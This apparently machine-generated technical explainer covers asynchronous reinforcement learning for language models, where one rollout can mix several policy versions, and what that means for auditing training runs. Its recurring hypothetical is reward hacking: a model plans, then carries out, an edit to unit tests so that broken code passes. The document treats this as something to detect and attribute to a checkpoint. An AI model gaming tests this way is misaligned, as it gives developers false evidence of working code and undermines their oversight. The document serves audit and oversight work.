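# Auditing reinforcement learning runs whose rollouts come from several policy versions

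## How training runs came to mix policy versions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and then making the choices in its better attempts more probable. Developers of large language models use it mostly to improve reasoning, coding and tool use, after a long first stage called pre-training in which the model learns to predict text. Engineers call the model being trained the policy because it works as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Each training step changes the weights, the billions of numbers behind those probabilities, and so produces a new policy version, which engineers usually number by that step.

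According to *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), most large systems still generated each batch of answers with a single policy version as of May 2025. A round of training then produced a newer version, which generated the next batch. Many systems now generate answers and update weights at the same time, so a batch holds answers from several versions, and a long answer may begin under one version and end under another. This complicates auditing for anyone, inside or outside the company, who has to establish afterwards what a model did during training.

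### The training loop

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reduces reinforcement learning to a cycle of generation, assessment and training. Generation starts from a prompt, a single task from a dataset. The policy generates its answer token by token and, if the task requires it, runs tools and receives their results. The prompt, generated tokens, tool calls and tool results together make up a rollout, also called a trajectory.

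Assessment assigns the rollout a reward, usually a single number. In mathematics and programming, an automatic verifier can compare the final answer with a known one or run unit tests. For other tasks, developers train a reward model on human preferences or use another language model as a judge. The training code then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight so that well-rewarded tokens become more probable and badly rewarded ones less probable. An optimizer step moves the weights a little in that direction, and the cycle starts again with the new policy version.

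Whether a reward counts as good depends on what else the policy could have done with the same prompt. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts per prompt and grades them on a curve. As Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Li2SAO*, each rollout gets an advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

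and every token the model wrote in that rollout carries the same A. Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the problem and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The two successes get about +1.62 and the six failures about −0.54. If all eight succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. The arithmetic needs the whole group, so the trainer can use none of the eight rollouts until the slowest has finished.

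### Why taking turns wastes hardware

Generating rollouts is the slow part of reinforcement learning for language models. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries for this kind of training, works through a typical GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts each, 512 in total. At 32,000 tokens each, the rollouts total about 16 million tokens. A model with 32 billion weights on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, generates about 1,200 tokens a second across all rollouts combined, so the batch takes about 3.7 hours. Eight such GPUs would need about 28 minutes. With short answers of 2,000 tokens, the single GPU would finish in 14 minutes, so most of the delay comes from long chains of thought, the reasoning text that models write before they answer.

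Even 3.7 hours is too low, because the estimate assumes the GPU stays at full throughput until the last token. Rollouts for one prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the short ones finish, the GPU has fewer sequences to process in parallel, so its throughput drops. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) measured this effect. The batch can't finish until the few longest rollouts do.

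*Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on a training library, describes a loop in which generation and training take turns. The trainer sits idle until the slowest trajectory returns, and then the generating machines sit idle until the optimizer finishes. Tasks that involve tools lengthen the wait for trajectories, because test suites and web requests add delays. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment with an 8-billion-weight model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training.

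### Separate machines and a buffer

Generation and training have to alternate if they share the same GPUs, so the first step away from the synchronous loop was to split the hardware. One pool of GPUs runs an inference engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that generates rollouts from a copy of the weights. The other runs the trainer, which computes gradients and produces new policy versions. Finished rollouts wait in a buffer until the trainer uses them. Every library in Hugging Face's survey that actually overlaps generation with training has this layout.

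The depth of the buffer limits how far the engine's policy version can lag behind the trainer's. If the buffer holds one batch, the engine generates the next batch while the trainer works on the current one, and each batch still comes from a single version, one update old. Several libraries use this limit. Others allow a handful of batches in flight, and a few stream rollouts with no fixed limit. Once several batches are in flight, a training batch can easily contain rollouts from different versions, because a rollout that took an hour may arrive at the same time as one that took a minute.

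The trainer also has to send new weights back to the engine, usually by a direct broadcast from GPU to GPU, which takes 100 to 500 milliseconds by Hugging Face's estimate. The harder part is deciding what to do with rollouts that are still unfinished when the weights arrive. vLLM's documentation describes three modes. In "abort" mode, the default, the engine drops them. In "wait" mode, it lets them finish under the old weights before updating, which again means waiting for the slowest ones. In "keep" mode, it pauses them and resumes after the update, so the first part of an answer comes from the old weights and the rest from the new.

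### Changing the weights in the middle of an answer

The third option is an in-flight weight update, which loads new weights without waiting for sequences in progress to finish. Piché and colleagues introduced the term for language models. In their algorithm, the generating process keeps a fixed number of sequences in progress. On each pass, it sends any finished sequences to the trainer's queue, replaces them with new prompts, loads new weights if any are available, and generates the next tokens. The trainer runs in parallel, and on each pass it makes its latest weights available, takes a batch from the queue, and makes one optimizer step.

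When the weights are updated during generation, the first tokens of a long answer come from an older policy version than the last ones. The maximum lag, in versions, is the time to generate a sequence divided by the time per training step, rounded up. If an answer takes ten minutes and a step takes one, the first token is ten versions old when the last one appears. Piché and colleagues used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 H100s, and reached the same reward about twice as fast as with a conventional loop. The speedup is approximate because they partly estimated the conventional loop's speed from runs on fewer machines.

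AReaL, a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, reached much the same design independently. When new weights arrive, its workers interrupt every generation in progress and load the new version. They discard the KV cache (intermediate results for earlier tokens, stored for reuse in generating later ones), recompute it under the new weights and continue the unfinished sequences. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Fu and colleagues report that 250 training steps took 14.8 hours, against 41.0 for a synchronous variant of the same system, which is the paper's headline speed-up of 2.77 times. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model scored 42.2 when trained with AReaL and 42.0 with the synchronous variant.

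Accounts conflict on how AReaL handles unfinished rollouts. A March 2026 Hugging Face survey lists it among the systems that hold back new requests at an update and let running sequences finish, which would leave each sequence with one version. The AReaL paper and the project's documentation instead describe interrupting the sequences. According to the guide *Running GRPO on GSM8K Dataset*, AReaL pauses the servers and interrupts all generations in flight, transfers the weights, updates the version number, and resumes with a recomputed cache. A second guide, *Asynchronous RL*, confirms that one trajectory can span several policy versions. The survey may be mistaken, or it may describe a release that behaved differently. To find out whether a run contains mixed-version rollouts, an auditor should check that run's code and settings rather than rely on the name of the library.

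Asynchronous training, in which generation and weight updates run at the same time, spread quickly. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard way to scale reinforcement learning for language models, and technical reports from the same year support this. *Motif 3* (2026) describes in-flight updates to a model with 314 billion weights after every optimizer step, with a brief pause and no recomputation of the cache. In the run described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rollouts also continued under new weights, and the average token was five versions behind the trainer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes two setups. For some of its specialist models, the engine stopped at batch boundaries, so no trajectory was more than one version old. For those that used tools over many turns, generation ran without such stops, and interrupted episodes resumed under the updated policy.

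Some developers control more carefully when new weights take effect. The system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) interrupts generation, waits for a safe boundary, installs the weights, raises the version number and only then admits new requests. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the trainer sends out weights every second optimizer step, the engine clears its cache, and each step of a rollout uses only one version. An agent's fifty-step task can still span many versions. None of these reports covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is only a reasonable guess that those companies follow the same practice.

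### Staleness and its remedies

Staleness, or lag, is the number of versions between the policy that generated some data and the policy now training on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits in the buffer. Longer answers accumulate more lag during generation, regardless of the state of the buffer.

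Stale data do harm because the standard algorithms assume that the rollouts came from the policy they are adjusting, or one very close to it. The harm depends on how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The number of versions is a poor measure of this, because ten small updates may change a policy less than one large one. Piché and colleagues tracked a statistic called effective sample size, which is 1 when the data match the current policy exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Their maximum lag was higher than in any of the conventional runs they compared, yet the effective sample size was about the same as in a conventional run that made eight optimizer steps per batch of rollouts.

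The simplest remedy is to reject old samples. The system records a version number with each rollout, and the trainer drops any rollout that is too many versions behind, which wastes the compute used to generate it. With GRPO, this can waste more than one rollout, because removing a rollout changes its group's mean reward. The filter in *TeleChat to Xing4* therefore discards the whole group when one trajectory is too old.

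A developer can also prevent old samples by bounding the queue. AReaL accepts a new generation request only while

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of trajectories generated since the run began, B the batch size, i the current version and η the maximum staleness (the half-brackets mean rounding down). Take a batch of 512, a current version of 10 and η = 4. The system may then go up to 7,680 trajectories, which is fifteen batches. The trainer has used ten of them, so five can be in progress or waiting, and the last of the five will reach the trainer at version 14, four versions after it started. Setting η to 0 gives back the synchronous loop, which AReaL's guide recommends for debugging and puts at about half the speed.

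The third remedy leaves stale data in the batch and reweights them. This is importance sampling correction. Let q be the probability with which the engine sampled a token, under whichever version was loaded at that moment, and p the probability that the policy now in training gives the same token in the same context. The importance ratio is

ρ = p / q

and a ratio above 1 means that the current policy would choose the token more often than the old one did. In a mixed-version rollout the version behind q changes along the sequence, so each token needs its own q. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a practical reason to store q at the moment of sampling: a later recomputation may not recover it, because the trainer and the inference engine can disagree about probabilities even with nominally the same policy.

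Very large ratios would let a few tokens dominate an update, so nearly every method limits them. The classic limit comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. For each token the trainer maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" pushes ρ back to the nearer end of the interval if it lies outside. Say the engine sampled a token with probability 0.20, the current policy gives it 0.30, and ε is 0.2. Then ρ is 1.5 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If the rollout did well and A is +1, the expression equals 1.2. It stays at 1.2 however much more probable the token becomes, so this token adds nothing to the gradient. If A is −1, the smaller value is −1.5 and the token pushes the weights at full strength, because here the policy has moved towards a choice that turned out badly.

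With stale data this limit has a side effect. It measures movement from the old policy, so it holds the new policy close to a version that training has already improved on. Fu and colleagues measure from a more recent policy instead, in practice the weights just before the current training step. If r is the probability that this recent policy gives the token, their objective is

(r / q) · min( (p / r)·A, clip(p / r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

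When r is 0.28, p/r is about 1.07, which is inside the interval, and r/q is 1.4. Their product is still 1.5, but the token now contributes to the gradient. Piché and colleagues use a simpler rule that multiplies the gradient by ρ, capped at 5, and the token also contributes under that rule.

Fu and colleagues tested how much the correction matters by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model at different staleness limits, using either the ordinary clipped objective or their own. They scored the models on AIME 2024.

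| Maximum staleness η | Ordinary objective | With the separate recent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| no limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the new objective, a lag of up to eight versions lowered the score by about a point at most, and unlimited lag lowered it by five. The results without it are harder to interpret. A limit of 4 did far worse than a limit of 16, which staleness alone can hardly explain. The paper gives no error bars for its large end-to-end experiments, which were each run once with a fixed random seed, so the collapse at 4 may be due to one unlucky run. It seems safe to conclude from the rest of the table that the correction helps, but the size of the benefit at any one setting is uncertain.

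Correcting for stale rollouts also has drawbacks. The mathematical analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that stale rollouts can produce large importance ratios and a noisy gradient if the ratios are not clipped, but that clipping introduces a bias through which delay slows convergence. Developers therefore tend to combine remedies. The trainer in *Motif 3*, for example, discards any trajectory more than one optimizer step old, waits if the right batch is not ready, and keeps importance weights between 0.2 and 5.0.

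### What an auditor needs to know

All of this work evaluates version mixing by its effects on speed and stability. By that standard, mixing is harmless if the model's scores keep rising. Auditors have other concerns, but few published sources discuss them, so the difficulties below are inferences from how the systems work.

A model given a programming task may edit the tests so that its broken code passes. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a judge model that checked for it during training. An auditor who finds such an edit will want to know which version of the model made it. In a synchronous run, it was the version that generated the batch. In an asynchronous run, the model may plan the edit under one version and carry it out under another, three updates later. Fu and colleagues prove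 that such a rollout is mathematically equivalent to a sample from a single combined policy. The training algorithm can therefore treat the rollout as coming from one policy, but that policy may not match any set of weights the developer could have saved.

The auditor may next ask whether anyone can reproduce the incident. Loading one saved version and repeating the prompt will not recreate a switch of weights at a particular token, and when the switch happened depended on how fast other machines were running at the time.

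Another question is what the developer can claim about the run as a whole, for instance that the model stopped tampering with tests after a certain step. Rollouts from before and after that step will have trained the same version. The Beam system also dropped rollouts that ran past their deadlines before they reached the trainer, and a model can misbehave in those as easily as in any other. Beam's judge examined only rollouts that had passed the task's verifier, and the developers revised the judge's instructions during the run as the model found new hacks. A falling count of detected cases could therefore reflect a change in the policy, in the judge or in the selection of rollouts the judge examined.

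## What it means to say which model produced an output

A developer who finds a rollout in which the model edited the tests can identify the model that produced it at the level of the run, the batch, the rollout or the token. A correct answer at one level can be too coarse to be useful at the next.

Naming the run as the source of an output identifies the starting model, data, code and settings behind every policy version. This is always correct, but it gives an auditor little information. A run of 1,000 optimizer steps produces 1,000 versions, and the early ones may never edit a test file while the late ones do so routinely.

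A batch-level answer lists the versions whose rollouts entered one training step. This is relevant to what the model learned from the incident, because the optimizer updates on the whole batch at once. Under GRPO, a rollout that edits the tests and earns 1 while the other seven in its group earn 0 gets an advantage of about 2.47. If three of the others also earn 1, its advantage is only 0.94. Those other rollouts may come from different versions, so the strength of the reinforcement can depend on versions that did not produce the edit.

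A rollout can be labeled with one version number or a list of them. *Motif 3* describes a system that puts a single version tag on each trajectory, even though the model's weights can change while the trajectory is being generated. When they do, the tag is wrong for some of the tokens, though only by about one version, because the system limits staleness to one step.

The most fine-grained approach labels each token with the policy version whose weights the engine held when it sampled that token. Bai and colleagues write the version for token t as v_t and allow it to change within a trajectory. They also mark each position 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the environment returned it. An auditor needs that mark too, because no policy version produced the environment's text, such as test suite output in the middle of a rollout.

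### The probability of a mixed-version rollout

Write h_t for everything that comes before token t: the prompt, the earlier tokens and any tool results. Write π_v(y_t | h_t) for the probability that version v gives to token y_t in that context. If the tool results and the moments of the weight updates are taken as given, the probability of the model's tokens is

P = π_v₁(y₁ | h₁) × π_v₂(y₂ | h₂) × … × π_v_T(y_T | h_T)

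where v₁, v₂ and so on are the versions that sampled each token. In a single-version rollout they are all the same, and P is the probability that one checkpoint gives to the whole text.

In a hypothetical rollout, the model decides whether to open the test file and then whether to edit it. The old version opens the file with probability 0.5 and, once it is open, edits it with probability 0.1. The new version opens it with probability 0.2 and then edits it with probability 0.6. Alone, the old version edits the tests in 5% of rollouts and the new one in 12%. If the update happens between the two decisions, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Neighbouring versions rarely differ this much, but the same arithmetic applies to small differences. A behaviour can therefore be more common in mixed rollouts than in rollouts from either version alone, and an auditor who tests the two checkpoints separately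 will underestimate how often it occurs.

When the weights change partway through a rollout, a single checkpoint could match the resulting mixed distribution only if, on every prompt, it behaved like the old version until the token at which the new weights arrived and like the new version from then on. Training does not push any checkpoint toward this behavior.

The proof by Fu and colleagues that a mixed rollout amounts to a sample from one combined policy does not contradict this. Their policy takes the probabilities for each token from whichever version sampled it. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, point out that this fails with a second rollout. If two rollouts start from the same prompt, one under version 118 and the other under 119, the combined policy would need two different probabilities for the same first token. Which version applies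 depends on timing in the cluster, and that makes the overall distribution intractable. They propose a separate policy for each rollout instead. Their post is unfinished and its experiments are still running, but this argument does not depend on the results. An auditor therefore cannot load the combined policy and try it on a new prompt, because it describes only how one rollout was generated.

### Mixtures from the simplest to the hardest

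In the simplest kind of mixed batch, each rollout comes from a single policy version, but the version varies between rollouts. A rollout's version number then identifies the checkpoint that produced it, and an auditor who has that checkpoint can query it directly.

When the weights change within a rollout and the engine recomputes its KV cache, attribution has to be per token, but a real checkpoint still produced each token. For example, after a switch to version 120, the engine uses that version's weights to process all the text so far and sample the next token. That text may include a plan that an earlier version generated.

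Many systems save time by not recomputing the cache after a weight update. The cache holds keys and values for each earlier token. If the engine keeps it after an update, as Tong and colleagues explain, the new weights compute the query for the next token, but the keys and values it is matched against come from the old weights. The resulting distribution is not one that either version would produce alone. After several updates, the cache contains segments from different versions, and each segment depends on the ones before it. For example, if version 118 computed the first segment, version 119 computed the second using version 118's keys and values for the first. Reproducing the sampler therefore requires rebuilding the segments in order, each with the version that originally computed it.

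Three groups have measured how much this matters, using very different gaps between the old and new weights. Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every optimizer step, then simulated rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens with a maximum lag of 32 versions. They compared each kind of rollout with the newest version using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Divergence was only slightly higher when they kept the old cache than when they recomputed it, and in both cases it was far lower than when they sampled everything from one old version.

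Stale caches look less harmless in longer contexts. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding model and tested it after 32,000 tokens of context with caches ten updates old. The stale caches shifted the next-token distributions by a KL divergence of 0.00072 nats per token. That was 5.7 times the difference caused by numerical error alone, which they measured by computing the same context in one pass and in two. Their model combines ordinary attention with layers that carry a running state, and a stale state was about as harmful as a stale attention cache. They decided to rebuild both after each update.

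Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested cache reuse across much larger gaps, between public releases of a model. In one test, the cached text held many key-value records and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a model without post-training, usually restated the question and scored 0%. The same base model scored 91% when it used a 2,000-token cache computed by the post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the cache carried over the post-trained model's processing of the instruction. A full round of post-training separates the two models, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to neighbouring training steps, but the result shows that a cache can pass on a model's behavioural tendencies as well as facts.

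Tao and colleagues also found that an average can conceal changes in individual answers. When Flash's successor used Flash's cache for 32,000 tokens of records, its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.3%, but it lost 13 of its 49 correct answers while gaining 24 new ones. An auditor investigating why one rollout went wrong therefore can't rely on a stable average score.

Stale caches can also affect rollouts that begin after an update. According to vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* guide, the developer chooses whether to clear the cache when the engine pauses, and the hashes that identify cached blocks of text do not include the weights. This suggests that if the developer keeps the cache, a new rollout whose system prompt is already cached could reuse values computed by the previous version, even though all of its tokens would be labeled with the new version.

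The hardest case is an engine that keeps generating while it receives new weights one parameter at a time. Hugging Face found this in the in-flight mode of open-instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI. A token generated during the transfer may pass through some layers with new weights and others with old ones, so it comes from a model that the trainer never produced and nobody saved. To rebuild that model, an auditor would need both checkpoints and a log of which parameters had arrived before each token. PipelineRL avoids the problem by swapping all parameters between two tokens, which pauses generation for a few milliseconds.

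### The engine's copy of the weights

Even a rollout from a single version comes from the inference engine's copy of the model, which can behave differently from the trainer's copy. Engines often use quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, and they add numbers in a different order from the trainer. *KV4-RL* (2026) describes a system whose engine keeps its KV cache in four-bit numbers. Importance sampling reweights the sampled tokens to correct for differences in their probabilities, but it can't change which contexts the engine reached. If rounding led a rollout to open the test file, reweighting changes how much the model learns from that rollout, but the rollout still includes opening the file.

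Liu and colleagues scored the same 2.3 million tokens with identical weights in both programs and found a mismatch of about 0.000094 nats per token. During training, with policy lag included, the mismatch was about 0.0003 before they aligned the two programs' arithmetic and 0.00012 afterwards. They warn that the figures come from different samples, so subtracting the first from the last doesn't isolate staleness. Still, a sizeable part of the difference between a rollout and the trainer's policy may be unrelated to versions. "Version 118" therefore means version 118 as a particular engine ran it, with a particular number format and cache.

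### Dividing responsibility for one rollout

In a hypothetical rollout of 24,000 tokens, version 118 sampled tokens 1 to 9,000, version 119 sampled tokens 9,001 to 17,000, and version 120 sampled the rest. Tokens 8,400 to 8,500, in the chain of thought, contain a plan to make the tests pass by changing them. The edit comes at token 18,200. The token-level record shows that version 118 wrote the plan and version 120 made the edit. It does not show whether version 120 would have made the edit without the plan, or whether version 118 would have carried out its own plan.

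An auditor could investigate by resampling, which means cutting the rollout at several points and having each version continue many times from the text before each cut. For example, the auditor might run 200 continuations for each combination of cut point and version, each under a single version with a freshly computed cache, and count those that edit the tests.

| Text kept from the original rollout | Version 118 | Version 119 | Version 120 |
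|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Up to token 8,399, just before the plan | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Up to token 8,500, just after the plan | 41% | 46% | 58% |
| Up to token 18,199, just before the edit | 71% | 74% | 90% |

The version is the same throughout each column, so differences within a column show the influence of the text. Under version 118, the plan raises the rate from 6% to 41%. Differences within a row show the influence of the version, since all its cells use the same text. Before the plan, the three versions differ by no more than chance would produce with 200 samples each. After it, version 120 carries out the edit 17 percentage points more often than version 118, a gap more than three times its standard error.

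So the plan looks like the turning point. It seems incidental that version 118 wrote it, since the other versions would have edited the tests about as often from the same place. To confirm this, the auditor should also count how many continuations from token 8,399 contain their own plan.

Using the table to divide responsibility between the plan and the version requires a choice about how to treat the order of the changes. The rate rises 52 points, from 6% for version 118 in the second row to 58% for version 120 in the third. If the auditor adds the plan first and then changes the version, the plan accounts for 35 points and the version for 17. In the opposite order, the version accounts for 2 points and the plan for 50. Averaging the two orders gives 42.5 points for the plan and 9.5 for the version. These averages are the Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to split a joint result.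 Averaging is a convention, and a report that gives only the averages would hide the main finding, that the version matters little unless the plan is present.

The test needs about 37 million tokens to fill the table if the continuations end about where the original did. That would take eight and a half hours on one H100, at the 1,200 tokens a second that Hugging Face gives for a 32-billion-weight model. The developer must also have saved all three versions and be able to restore the files and tools as they stood at each cut. If the files and tools aren't restored, the continuations start in a different environment from the original.

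Even perfect records leave some questions open. The percentages describe tendencies across many continuations, not the cause of a single rollout. A version that cheats in 6% of continuations may have cheated here by chance, and resampling cannot distinguish chance from a cause peculiar to that sample. The tendency may also have begun before the written plan. The rate had already tripled under version 118 before the plan appeared, so something in the first 8,399 tokens raised it, and the auditor would need to cut the rollout at more points to find out what. If the original engine kept stale caches, continuations with fresh ones test a slightly different sampler. The table also doesn't show why version 118 had this tendency, which depends on the rollouts that trained it, and those came from earlier versions.

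### Whether neighbouring versions differ enough to matter

One objection to this effort is that versions 118 and 120 are only two optimizer steps apart. If neighbouring versions are practically the same model, it hardly matters which one made the edit.

The objection can be put in numbers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies can give to any event, such as "the rollout edits the tests". Pinsker's inequality limits it:

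total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. *RebaseKV* (2026) applies this rule to stale caches in systems of cooperating models and concludes that a small mismatch per token accumulates over a long response. If two versions differ by an average of k nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between their distributions over T tokens to at most √(Tk / 2).

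If k = 0.0001, the probabilities of any behaviour under versions 119 and 120 can differ by at most √0.025, or about 0.16, over 500 tokens. So if version 119 edits the tests in 1% of continuations of that length, version 120 does so in at most 17%, which is a loose limit for a rare behaviour. Over 20,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, the most that any two probabilities can differ, so it rules out nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter at large divergences, but it lowers the limit only to 0.93.

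The assumed figure of 0.0001 is realistic, since it is close to the 0.00012 that Liu and colleagues measured during training. But their measurement includes both policy lag and numerical mismatch, and they found nearly as much mismatch when the weights were identical. The difference between neighbouring versions may therefore be much smaller than 0.0001. At a tenth of that figure, the limit over 20,000 tokens is still 0.32.

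These are upper limits, and the true difference is probably far below them. Most of the divergence between two versions may be differences in phrasing that have no effect on whether the model cheats. But a low average divergence can still allow a large change in one decision. An average of 0.0001 nats per token over 20,000 tokens adds up to 2 nats. Raising the probability of "yes" in a single yes-or-no decision from 5% to 70% takes about 1.5 nats, if every rollout reaches that decision once and all other tokens stay the same. Anyone who wants to treat neighbouring versions as interchangeable in long rollouts should therefore measure the behaviour in question under both versions instead of relying on the average divergence.

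### Finishing each rollout under one version

A developer can avoid mixed-version rollouts and still train asynchronously. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan that runs several versions side by side. Each group of GPUs in the generating pool holds one version. A rollout finishes under the version it started with, while new prompts go mostly to the latest one. The system runs at most K versions at once and replaces the oldest with a newer one only after every rollout from the oldest has finished and gone to training.

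As an old version's rollouts finish, each of its GPUs may have only one or two long answers left to generate. A central scheduler therefore moves the remaining rollouts onto fewer machines and loads newer weights on the rest. Each rollout's KV cache moves with it and remains valid because the destination machine holds the same weights, so the system avoids the recomputation that mixed-version systems face at every update.

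On 128 GPUs with a 32-billion-weight model, the system processed about 34,000 tokens a second. That was 2.12 times the speed of synchronous training, 1.11 times that of the developers' own mixed-version implementation, and 1.76 times that of the mixed-version mode in Slime, an open-source library. The difference between the two mixed-version results shows that much of any such comparison reflects how well each system was built. On 4,096 accelerators with a model of roughly 500 billion weights, generation ran 3.6 times as fast as in a synchronous system on mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks.

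The design depends heavily on its scheduler. Without it, generation on the large model took 2.30 times as long as in synchronous training. The scheduler's work of balancing loads and moving rollouts took about 4% of running time. The developer also has to choose K by hand, and rollouts grow older than they would with in-flight updates. In the invented example, version 118 would have generated all 24,000 tokens, whereas with in-flight updates version 120 would have generated the last ones.

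*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, has a similar design. After each update, the trainer sends the new weights to relay processes in the CPU memory of the generating machines, and each machine loads them when it finishes its current rollouts. Laminar also moves the last long rollouts of a version onto a few machines. On mathematics tasks, its throughput averaged 1.39 times that of AReaL.

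Both groups also report better training with single-version rollouts. With K set to 3, DORA's reward over 100 steps stayed close to that of synchronous training, while the mixed-version system ended lower. Laminar reached a given reward 1.59 to 1.77 times as fast as the best alternative, a synchronous system. Piché and colleagues had found no harm from mixing versions. Their learning curves with in-flight updates matched those of conventional training until the conventional runs became unstable. The evidence against mixing is suggestive at best. Each group tested its own system, and AReaL ran with a different inference engine, trainer and learning algorithm from Laminar, so comparing those two systems doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

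Hu and colleagues also derive a guaranteed lower limit on improvement. If each update changes the policy by a bounded amount, the penalty for old data in that limit grows at most in proportion to K. The guarantee is of little use to an auditor because it concerns average reward, which also rises when a model gets more reward by editing tests.

Generating each rollout with a single version would make attribution easier whether or not it improves learning. In the example, the plan and the edit would come from the same version, so an auditor could study both with one checkpoint. Batches would still mix versions, and the engine's copy of the model would still differ from the trainer's. But the systems that keep each rollout to one version were at least as fast as the mixed-version systems they were tested against, so a developer can't easily argue that speed requires mixed-version rollouts.

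### How old a rollout is

Systems also attach an age to each rollout, but they define it differently. Suppose the trainer is at version 120 when the example rollout finishes and at version 122 when it uses the rollout.

| Definition of staleness | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Lag of the oldest token at training time | 4 |
| Mean lag over all tokens at training time | 3.08 |
| Part of the mean that arose during generation | 1.08 |
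| Part of the mean that arose while waiting | 2 |
| Trainer's version at the finish, minus the starting version | 2 |

Piché and colleagues use the first definition when they report a maximum lag. The next three come from *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* Sheng and colleagues call the last one inherent staleness. They define it for rollouts with a single version, and it excludes any wait in the buffer. A limit of three versions would admit this rollout under the last definition and reject it under the first two.

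The unit of staleness also varies. Laminar's trainer takes 16 optimizer steps in each iteration and numbers its weights by iteration, so a staleness of 4 covers 64 optimizer steps. Its inherent staleness is typically under 3 and never exceeded 4 in the experiments. An auditor should convert every reported lag into optimizer steps before comparing runs.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* shows why it is useful to separate the lag a rollout builds up during generation from the lag it builds up while waiting for training. When generation outpaced training, finished rollouts piled up in the buffer and their waiting time grew, while the lag from generation stayed fairly steady. The paper's proposed remedy, PACE, discards rollouts in proportion to the surplus. With 1,500 rollouts in the buffer and a target of 1,000, it aims to reject a third. It chooses which to reject by counting waiting time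 in full but discounting the lag from generation if newer weights still give similar probabilities to the text already written. At equal running time, PACE raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training.

An auditor could use that comparison of probabilities as a first test, since it takes little compute. Rescoring the plan at token 8,400 under versions 119 and 120 would show whether they assign its wording about the same probability as version 118 did. It would not show how often they would produce the same plan in different words, which still has to be measured by resampling.

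A rollout's age also correlates with its task, which can mislead comparisons of behaviour across versions. In DORA's logs of 365,120 responses, those with no lag passed 58.9% of the time and those one version old passed 55.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to harder problems, which need longer answers that finish later and so get a higher staleness label. The median lengths, 1,015 and 1,495 tokens, are consistent with this. The gap nearly vanished when they compared problems of similar difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the pass rate of the same responses. Groups sorted by pass rate will have similar pass rates whether or not staleness does any harm, so this check can't confirm their explanation, though it is plausible. Old rollouts could likewise look more prone to reward hacking because they come from harder tasks. To separate the effects of age and difficulty, a developer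 would have to measure each task's difficulty independently, for instance by having one fixed version attempt every task.

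## What a rollout's record must contain

A provenance record is the stored data linking a rollout to the weights, code, settings and reward that produced it, and to its later use in training. An auditor who wants to resample a suspicious rollout needs to know which policy version sampled each token, and needs that version's weights. The developer has to store both during the run, because the trainer overwrites its weights at every optimizer step.

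### Version labels in vLLM

vLLM can report which weights sampled each token, provided the developer's training script does four things in order at every update:

1. Pause generation in "keep" mode, which freezes unfinished requests.
2. Load the new weights.
3. Set a label for them, such as "120", while generation is still paused.
4. Resume generation.

When a sequence finishes, its output includes one span per label, with a start position, an end position and the label itself. In the hypothetical rollout of 24,000 tokens, version 118 plans to change the tests and version 120 changes them. If the engine generated this rollout as a single request, the spans would be 0 to 9,000 for "118", 9,000 to 17,000 for "119" and 17,000 to 24,000 for "120". Positions count from zero, and each span stops just before its end position, so the edit at the 18,200th token is at position 18,199, in the third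 span. Agents that use vLLM's OpenAI-compatible API get the spans only if they ask for them in the request.

The labels are free strings, and vLLM's documentation warns that the engine neither orders nor checks them. A separate command can change the label without changing the weights. If a script loads version 120 but skips step 3, new tokens will still be labelled "119", and the record will look complete. If it swaps steps 3 and 4, the first tokens from the new weights may carry the old label. A developer who runs separate vLLM instances behind a load balancer must also set the label on each one.

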